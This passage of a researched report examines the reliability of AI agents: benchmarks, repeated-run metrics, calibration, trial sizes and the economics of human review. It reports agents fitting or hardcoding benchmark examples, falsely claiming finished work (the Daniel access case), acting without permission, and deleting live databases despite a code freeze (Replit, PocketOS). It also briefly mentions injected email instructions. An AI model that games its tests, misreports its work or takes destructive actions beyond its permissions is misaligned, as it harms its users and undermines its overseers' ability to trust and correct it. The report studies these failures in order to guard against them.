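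For a new agent or a new feature, the builder receives the full written requirements and two example cases. It can submit versions and see how they score on the examples. Six unseen cases then test the final version, including on written requirements that the examples don't illustrate.

Using OpenAI's Codex harness, five models each tried the ten tasks that required a new agent. These 50 attempts averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases. Only three scored above 50. Twenty scored zero, and eight of those were by the small model Qwen3.6. Eleven attempts scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development, but they averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

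Some builders fitted their work to the examples, and one of the eleven had written its two example cases into the code. This problem is clearest in the tasks about raising a score, because their example and unseen cases come from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders gained 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. In one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted incoming jobs by keyword and gave each familiar type a prepared set of instructions. It gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the unseen cases.

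Wang and colleagues also traced 270 runs of the newly built agents on unseen cases, and 157 of those runs (58 percent) produced no valid result, mostly because the program stopped with an error. These failures overlap with the fitted solutions, since a program can handle both examples and crash on a third case.

A model graded the source code of every new agent without running it, but the grades did not reveal which agents would fail. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures, the agents that scored zero on the unseen cases had an average code grade of 44.2, and the others averaged 45.8. The grades predicted success as poorly as the apparent quality of plans did in the household chores.

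When the task was to add features, Qwen3.6 never submitted anything. It typically ended its session right after announcing a plan. The other models submitted work in 33 attempts, and in 28 of these at least one new feature was missing, incomplete or never called. One documentation agent ran without errors but left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every unseen case. Models also failed to repair faults they had been told about. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts, the final version still violated a requirement that had been flagged in the feedback.

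Wang and colleagues found that two examples were much better than none, but four were no better than two. When they told the builder to write more test cases and run its agent on them, the average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, which is within normal variation, and barely changed on another. Weak tests may partly explain the lack of clear improvement. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that agents often write tests that look thorough but also pass on broken code, and that the top-scoring model wrote the fewest.

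AI judges scored the new agents and features, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the new agents although it was also one of the builders. That matters little for programs that crash, but more for partial scores. The tasks deliberately combine many requirements. The main comparison did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model.

### What current agents finish

The best agents now very rarely fail at well-specified software repairs. SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used test of long software tasks. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Scale AI and Reflection AI fixed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and a second engineer checked every revised instruction by solving the task from the text alone. The best agent solves 638 of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4 percent). On a set of 51 especially hard tasks, the best agent solves all but one.

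Some earlier failures were therefore probably due to faults in the tests. OpenAI makes the same point about tests taken from pull requests. These tests were written to check one particular change, so they can reject other correct solutions.

Agents do well outside benchmarks too. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, and Epoch AI found signs of work on a similar scale in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It examined 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026 and had three models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The models estimated that on a small but growing share of the days on which someone contributed, the output would have taken more than 24 hours. People directed the work, but the project did merge the changes.

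METR also reports that newer models appear to speed up experienced developers, whom early-2025 models had slowed down. The size of the speedup is uncertain because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the trial. METR thinks the true speedup is larger than it measured.

These results are compatible with *AgentSWE* because the tasks differ. A repair in an established project comes with a precise instruction and plenty of surrounding code to build on, while a new agent has to satisfy dozens of requirements at once, and its builder gets feedback on only two examples.

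### How a checker makes unreliable attempts useful

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

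Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read every line or trust Claude's account of the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the four things that needed checking: that the statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had accepted the proof.

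Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a proof that derives the result from an added assumption. One independent checker processed everything in under 28 minutes.

The code consists of 175,187 modules. If each had a 99.99 percent chance of being right and nothing checked them, they would all be right about one time in 40 million. In Lean, a module that contains a faulty step doesn't compile, so an agent can correct it before other modules build on it. The result can therefore be far more reliable than the model that produced it.

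A checker that makes mistakes offers much less protection. Suppose a share *q* of a model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are right is then

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

| Attempts that are right | Checker accepts no wrong results | Accepts 1% of them | Accepts 10% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
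| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

A model that is right once in a hundred attempts is still useful with an exact checker, if attempts and checks take little time and compute. But if the checker accepts every correct result and a tenth of the wrong ones, 91 percent of what it accepts from that model is wrong. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that the accepted result is right.

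The formula also overrates weak checkers because it assumes that *f* stays fixed. An agent that sees its scores adapts to the test, and its wrong answers become more likely to pass. This happened in the two examples in *AgentSWE*.

Even Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. A mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true may learn little from a 17-million-line proof, just as a maintainer may reject code that passes every test.

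### Work that no program can grade

For many kinds of work, only a person can check the results. Each check takes hours, and two reviewers may disagree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Such reviews are too slow and inconsistent to sort through a hundred attempts at every step.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out an assigned project on language models, which took about 100 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the project ideas, and human experts the other 19. Reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 as proposals, and new reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

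| | Effectiveness, as proposals | Effectiveness, after execution | Overall, as proposals | Overall, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| People's ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Expert readers rated the model's ideas above the human ones as written proposals, but the model's ideas lost that lead once they were carried out. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. Reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the ideas about equally for both groups. The results show that expert readers overrated the model's proposals more than the human ones. Because people carried out all the ideas, the study tests how well plausible proposals hold up in practice, not whether a model can carry out its own ideas.

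In 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents carry out the research as well. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model use to answer each one. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

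The agents' AI reviewers gave them usable criticism. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

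*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence of a chasm, since agents solve nearly all of a cleaned-up set of software repair tasks, while experts reject the research that agents produce. The claim that it is growing has weaker support, from fast progress on verifiable tasks and first results on open-ended ones in two papers by a team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. Showing a trend in open-ended work would require at least a second measurement.

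One reason to expect such a difference is that an exact checker can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so developers can train models on many verifiable tasks. However, tests can sometimes measure indirectly what is hard to score directly. Code quality is one example, because poor code makes later changes harder. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents a series of large requests on the same software, each starting from the code the agent wrote before. Ordinary tests can then detect some of the problems caused by the agent's earlier poor code.

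### How far the harness is to blame

Some of these failures may come from the harness. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.5 built agents for translating scientific papers. The one it built in Codex scored 21.8, and the one it built in another harness, OpenCode, scored 42.8. On the same task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 5.8 in Claude Code and 30.5 in DeepSeek's own harness. No harness was best for every model.

But each of those scores comes from a single attempt, and scores can vary widely even when the model, harness and task stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol added the same features to a tutoring agent three times in Codex and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A difference of 20 or 25 points between harnesses could therefore be due to chance. The harness is unlikely to explain the low scores on one task, building an agent that operates a desktop computer. Wang and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model and harness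 on it, and none scored above 19.7.

Kirgis and colleagues expected the same objection and repeated one of their two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Nearly all the failures recurred with the same time limit and budget. Since the model and the harness both changed, neither Opus 4.8 nor its harness can be the sole cause. The instructions may still have contributed, although the agents ignored several explicit ones, including the limit on the paper's length.

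## How consistently models succeed, and whether they can predict it

In the programming tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt at one task scored almost three times as high as its other two. Anyone who saw only that attempt would have greatly overestimated the model. One success proves that a model can do a task, but it is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. This inconsistency matters less if the model can predict which attempts will fail.

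### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The second formula is the same one used earlier for the chance of getting every step of a long task right, but applied to whole attempts. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, eight attempts all succeed 0.9⁸ = 43 percent of the time. All eight fail only once in 100 million times, so at least one success is almost certain.

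Pass@k suits work with a good checker, such as proving theorems in Lean, where one correct attempt is enough. Pass^k suits work in which every attempt has consequences, such as paying refunds. It comes from τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business software, leaves out pass@k on the grounds that people are unlikely to use agents by retrying many times until one attempt succeeds.

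Both measures are calculated for each task and then averaged, so the mix of tasks matters. Here are three invented sets of tasks with the same average success rate:

| Task set | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 100% | 43% |
| Half succeed always, half 80% of the time | 90% | 100% | 58% |
| Nine in ten succeed always, the rest never | 90% | 90% | 90% |

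For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. The third set is much easier to work with than the first, even though retries never help, because a user can learn which tasks the model fails and do those themselves. In the first set, any task may fail on any attempt.

Testers don't know a model's real success rate, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, one method estimates pass^8 as the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain only successes, which is 34.7 percent. Another method raises the observed 90 percent success rate to the eighth power, which gives 43 percent, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average. Published figures use both methods, so they are not always comparable.

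### Business tasks, twenty times each

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on office work. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. An agent talks to a simulated user, looks up records, applies the company's policy and changes a database. Every attempt starts from the same records. A program then compares the whole database with the expected result and fails the attempt if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary.

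The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Their pass^20 column seems to mix the two methods of estimation, so this table uses their counts of tasks:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed | After one success, chance that the other 19 runs also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 39% |
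| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 78% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 | 14% |

The last column divides the number of tasks a model always passed by the average number it passed per run.

Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra is much more consistent. It got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it is the better choice if a checker can pick out the successful attempts. Without a checker, Astra is the better choice because its successes usually repeat.

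Astra may have failed some of its 147 hopeless tasks because it read a policy differently from the task's author, rather than because it lacked ability. Each task accepts only one final state of the database, so a model with a different reading will fail every time. Li and colleagues tried to exclude tasks with several defensible outcomes, so different readings can explain only some of the failures.

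Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated user, which words its replies differently each time. In an audit of 15 models' runs, two AI judges flagged 6.3 percent of those replies as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The judges flagged 1.7 percent of replies in conversations with Claude Opus 5 but 24 percent in those with GPT-5.2, so the simulated user may have given faulty replies to some models more often than to others.

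### Everyday tasks and an inconsistent judge

The other large study, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers personal errands. Its 100 tasks are based on common requests to AI assistants, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party. The agent searches a folder of emails, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. Twelve models attempted each task in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per combination, for a total of 53,100 runs.

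On average, attempts succeeded 44.4 percent of the time. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 61.2 percent of cases, and all three did in 28.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra had the best average:

| GPT-6 Astra | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| If every task were equally uncertain | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

On most tasks, Astra again either succeeds consistently or fails consistently. When one attempt succeeded, the other two also did 78 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model. The gap between average success and success in every run is smaller in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that manage customer records. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5 percent on it and passed 78.2 percent of tasks in all three runs.

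The harness made little difference to the average across models, but it could matter for an individual model. Astra passed all three attempts on 54.7 percent of tasks in Codex but 37.7 percent in Claude Code.

The scoring is strict, because an attempt fails if it misses any one criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision, which the user had asked for. A user who only needs the right restaurant would therefore find these agents far more dependable than their scores. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to name the files in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. Without the criteria on naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's average would be 74.7 percent.

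The grading is inconsistent too. A model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some apparent differences between runs may therefore come only from the grading. Inconsistent grading also lowers pass^k more than it lowers the average pass rate, because one wrong fail makes the whole set of runs count as a failure.

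### Has reliability improved?

Princeton University tracks reliability across model generations as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain the method. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
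| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take the same actions and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does |

They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task from two benchmarks. The tasks were GAIA's 165 research and file-handling questions and the 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks that other researchers had found free of errors.

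Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The finding may not hold for the latest models, because GPT-6 Astra, which is not among them, was much steadier than GPT-5.4 in ThinkingBox.

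The reliability score also leaves less room for improvement than accuracy does. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale that ends at 1. One reason is the measure of outcome consistency, which for each task is

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. But five failures also give 1. The least accurate agent therefore has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.83 of the agent ranked first for reliability. This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from ability. It means, though, that a model can improve from never solving a task to solving it four times in five and lose consistency on the way.

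When repeating a task, agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". One run might check the booking and then the policy, and the next might do the reverse. Across the 15 agents, similarity between runs ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. Part of that gap comes from how the measures work, since choosing different actions lowers both scores while reordering them lowers only the second. Varying the order is harmless when either order works, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

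Tool failures did little damage to most models. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning did more, and how much varied widely between models.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that fails one task in ten is much more useful if it can predict which one. Calibration and discrimination are separate parts of this ability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 70 percent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 percent chance. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to tasks it will solve than to tasks it won't. AUROC, the measure used for the medical probe, is here the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

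Suppose two models each solve seven of ten tasks:

| Invented data | Confidence on the 7 solved | Confidence on the 3 failed | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 92% | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for every task, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which tasks to give it. Model B is overconfident by 22 points, yet a user who notices that it fails when it reports 85 percent confidence can correctly predict which tasks it will fail. Past results can therefore correct poor calibration, but not a lack of discrimination.

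HAL's overall predictability score is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It is 0.21 for Model A and 0.22 for Model B, so two models can score almost the same and still differ in the way that matters most to a user.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds 80 percent of the time, but its AUROC for discrimination is only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished, so even having done the task did not help it much in judging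 its result.

Faulty tests can make a model look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the task and reports success is scored as confidently wrong. Removing the flawed τ-bench tasks markedly improved measured calibration.

### Predicting success before and during the work

A prediction can only help a model decide whether to start a task if it comes before the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and better at telling the tasks apart, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

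In a second experiment, the model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Before each new offer, the model saw the results of its earlier jobs. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could already tell to some extent which tasks it could do. It didn't get better at this, but it learned to accept only about half the offers and so made money.

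All the models chose roughly as a rational player would given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were inaccurate. In the bandit games, by contrast, Gemma worked out the right choice and then made a different one.

Barkan and colleagues also asked agents to re-estimate their chance of success after every action while they repaired bugs from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on bugs they would fix and slowly on bugs they wouldn't. At first this made them better at telling the two apart, but they ended up worse at it than when they started. Models that reasoned at length predicted no better than the rest.

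The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but later work also finds overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success before tasks in a computer's command line. The table shows how far the predictions exceeded the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
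| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models predicted that they would do worse on the harder benchmark, but they underestimated how much worse. The smaller models' predictions were the least accurate, although accuracy matters most for these models because they have the most need to pass tasks to a stronger one.

Models can be overconfident even after they finish a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, after completing its attempts, estimated a 77 percent chance of success on average but succeeded in only 22 percent of them. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

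None of these studies shows that people would do better on the same tasks. Still, the errors are large enough that a model's stated probabilities are useful at best for ranking tasks by how likely it is to succeed, and even that ranking needs to be checked against results.

### Reporting work that was not done

Users rarely ask an agent for its probability of success. They read its last message, which usually says the job is done. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a guest who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest only finds out at check-in.

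Li and colleagues measured how often failed attempts looked finished, using 121,680 runs by 12 models. Of the 79,853 runs that failed, 85 percent ended with a message that marked the conversation as complete and asked no question. In 67 percent, the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and the last tool response contained no error.

These figures only approximate the rates of false claims. They may include runs in which the agent wrongly refused a request and ended cleanly without claiming to have done anything. The stricter count also misses some false claims, because it excludes every run whose last tool response was an error.

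One of those was a request from an employee, Daniel, who had permission to read an administration panel and wanted permission to edit it. The agent correctly worked out that Daniel's job allowed this and tried to grant him edit access. The tool returned an error because Daniel already had read access, which the agent had to revoke first. The agent then told Daniel, "I've updated your access accordingly," although his access had not changed.

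For users, the more useful number is the share of cleanly ended runs that had failed. That share was at least 62 percent, even if all 41,827 successful runs ended cleanly. It is this high partly because the 12 models together succeeded in only about a third of their runs. It would be lower for a model that succeeds more often, but a clean ending would still be poor evidence of success.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should state its uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. A model can follow both and still mislead users if it is overconfident, because the confidence it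 faithfully reports is too high.

Agents may benefit more from better information at the end of a task than from better intentions. The agent in Daniel's case had already used a tool that looks up a person's current access. If it had called the tool again before replying, the tool would still have returned "read_only".

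## Deciding what to hand over to a model

Since an agent's report of its own work is poor evidence of which jobs it can do, anyone who wants to use one needs another way to find out. Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to read customers' emails and enter their orders in its sales system. A wrong order costs the company $2,000 on average.

### Replacing the interview with a trial

The manager could interview the model, for example by asking how it would handle an email that changes an earlier order. This tests knowledge, and a good answer is weak evidence that the model will enter the right quantity when such an email arrives. In the tests by Oota and colleagues, the quality of an agent's written plan had almost no relation to whether it solved the task. An interview is more useful for finding gaps in the instructions. If the model doesn't mention that the company ships only full pallets,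 the instructions probably omit that rule.

The alternative is to test the agent on real work. The company collects emails that its staff have already dealt with and runs the agent on them in the harness it plans to use, with a copy of the sales system. After each run, a program compares the orders in the copy with the correct ones and ignores the agent's closing message. The emails in the trial must be different from those the company used to improve its instructions, because the instructions may fit those emails and little else, as happened to the builders in *AgentSWE*.

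The copy also has to be isolated so that a test order can't trigger a real confirmation to a customer. Even specialists get this wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's publications list.

### How many runs are enough

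If an agent fails in a share *f* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *f*, the company needs enough flawless runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*), or roughly 3 / *f*

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
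| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate under 1 percent, because an agent that fails 1 percent of the time would complete that many runs without a failure only about one time in 20.

The trial also rejects many good agents. One with a failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. A company can allow for some bad luck by planning a longer trial, with one permitted failure in 473 runs or two in 628. It has to choose the length beforehand, because extending the trial after each failure makes it too easy to pass.

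The company needs to test the agent on many different emails, because repeating the same few often adds little information. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on about three-quarters of the ThinkingBox office tasks. If an agent behaves that consistently, running it ten times on each of 30 emails gives little more information than running it once on each. Thirty runs can rule out a failure rate of 10 percent, but the company needs about 300 different emails to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

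Those emails must also resemble the ones the agent will receive later. A trial in March may include no Christmas orders. Attackers are a harder problem, since they look for inputs on which an agent fails. For example, someone could send an email with hidden instructions to ship goods to a new address. A low failure rate on honest emails doesn't show how the agent will handle such attacks, so the company has to test for them separately.

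### What a check is worth

A company that can't show a low enough failure rate can have someone check the agent's work. Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *d* the share of failures that the check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught failure and *c* the cost of one check. The check pays when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 90 percent of orders right, and an employee who checks each order catches 80 percent of the errors, at a cost of $30 per order in staff time. Each check then costs $30 and avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $160. The rule leaves out the cost of correcting errors, which the company should subtract from *L* if it is substantial.

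With these numbers, the check is no longer worthwhile once the agent gets more than 98.1 percent of orders right. Showing that the agent has reached that level would take 159 flawless runs, according to the formula for trial size.

Reviewing an agent's work can save more than it costs and still leave the agent more expensive than an employee. A fifth of the errors still get past the reviewer, at an average loss of $40 per order, so the agent and its reviewer cost $70 per order before the company pays for the model. An employee who enters an order for $25 and makes a mistake in one order out of 100 costs $45 per order, including the losses from mistakes, so the company is better off leaving the work with the employee.

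The answer changes with the reviewer, the model and the kind of failure:

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Loss avoided per check | Worth $30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 80% | $2,000 | $160 | Yes |
| Tired reviewer | 90% | 10% | $2,000 | $20 | No |
| Better model | 99% | 80% | $2,000 | $16 | No |
| Better model, irreversible failure | 99% | 80% | $200,000 | $1,600 | Yes |

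When a reviewer has stopped paying attention, the company saves money by dropping the check, but it would usually save more by fixing the check. If the model handles 90 percent of orders correctly, a check that catches 80 percent of errors saves a net $130 per order. Better models may make reviewers less attentive, because a reviewer who finds one error in 100 orders has less reason to stay alert than one who finds ten.

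Irreversible failures raise *L* because nobody can undo the damage, and a check only helps if it happens before the damage is done. A review the next morning can catch a wrong order before the goods leave the warehouse, but it can't prevent a deletion that happened overnight, so its *d* for that failure is zero, however careful the reviewer is.

The rule also uses averages, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $200,000 the same as a certain loss of $2,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $200,000 needs a separate limit on the largest loss it will risk, even when the average looks acceptable.

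Finally, *L* should include other people's losses. If a late delivery shuts a customer's restaurant for an evening, a wholesaler that counts only the refund it pays will check the model's work too little.

### Choosing which cases to check

Checking every order is often wasteful. In the original example, a check is worth the $30 only for orders with a failure risk above 1.9 percent. The company can't observe that risk directly, so it has to rely on signals such as order size, an unfamiliar customer or the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong, and for many models it is barely lower.

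*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. An organisation sets a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together. Software then searches a set of review policies for the cheapest one that meets the target, and tests it unchanged on new cases. The organisation can also limit risk, for example by capping the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. This accounts for the danger of bankruptcy, which the simple rule leaves out.

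When people review only finished work, the company can test many policies on the same saved runs. If reviewers can intervene during a run, their decisions affect what the agent does next, so testing each policy requires new runs or a simulation.

The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 was accurate on 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. But to meet a reliability target of 76 percent, clinicians had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet's. At a hypothetical price of $30 per review, GPT-5.4's reviews would cost $28,800 more for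 every 10,000 cases.

Both shares look high for such a small improvement. A clinician could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to 76 percent by correcting every error in a random 12 percent of its cases. The requirement for statistical evidence probably explains part of the difference, because a policy must be designed to exceed the target in order to meet it reliably on new cases. The results therefore suggest that two equally accurate models can need different amounts of review, but they are weaker evidence of how much review a hospital would need.

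### Advice and drafts

A model is safest to use when it only gives advice and people take every action. The main weakness is that a proposal can look better than it turns out to be, as Si and colleagues found with a model's research ideas. Users are protected if they know enough to reject bad advice, or can try it first with little effort or risk.

A model that makes poor decisions can still give useful advice. In *STOCKTAKE*, even the models that placed worse orders than a simple rule named most of the hidden disruptions. A manager could read such a model's warnings about the port while keeping control of the orders.

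When a model drafts work for a person to approve, the danger is that the work only looks finished. Code may pass its tests without being fit to merge, and an agent may report a change it never made. Reviewers therefore need to compare the draft with the original request and give little weight to the agent's summary. Software should first run the checks it can do exactly, such as recalculating a total price, so that reviewers have more time for the rest.

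Few companies will know what share of errors their reviewers catch, but they can measure it by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 80 percent, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own.

### Acting within limits

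An agent that acts without approval can do damage before anyone reads its work. The most important weakness at this level of autonomy is that the agent may break a rule even when it can state that rule.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had violated instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), one of the instructions was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The agent also wrote that the platform's rollback function could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered the data.

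A newer model did something similar nine months later. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway later restored the data.

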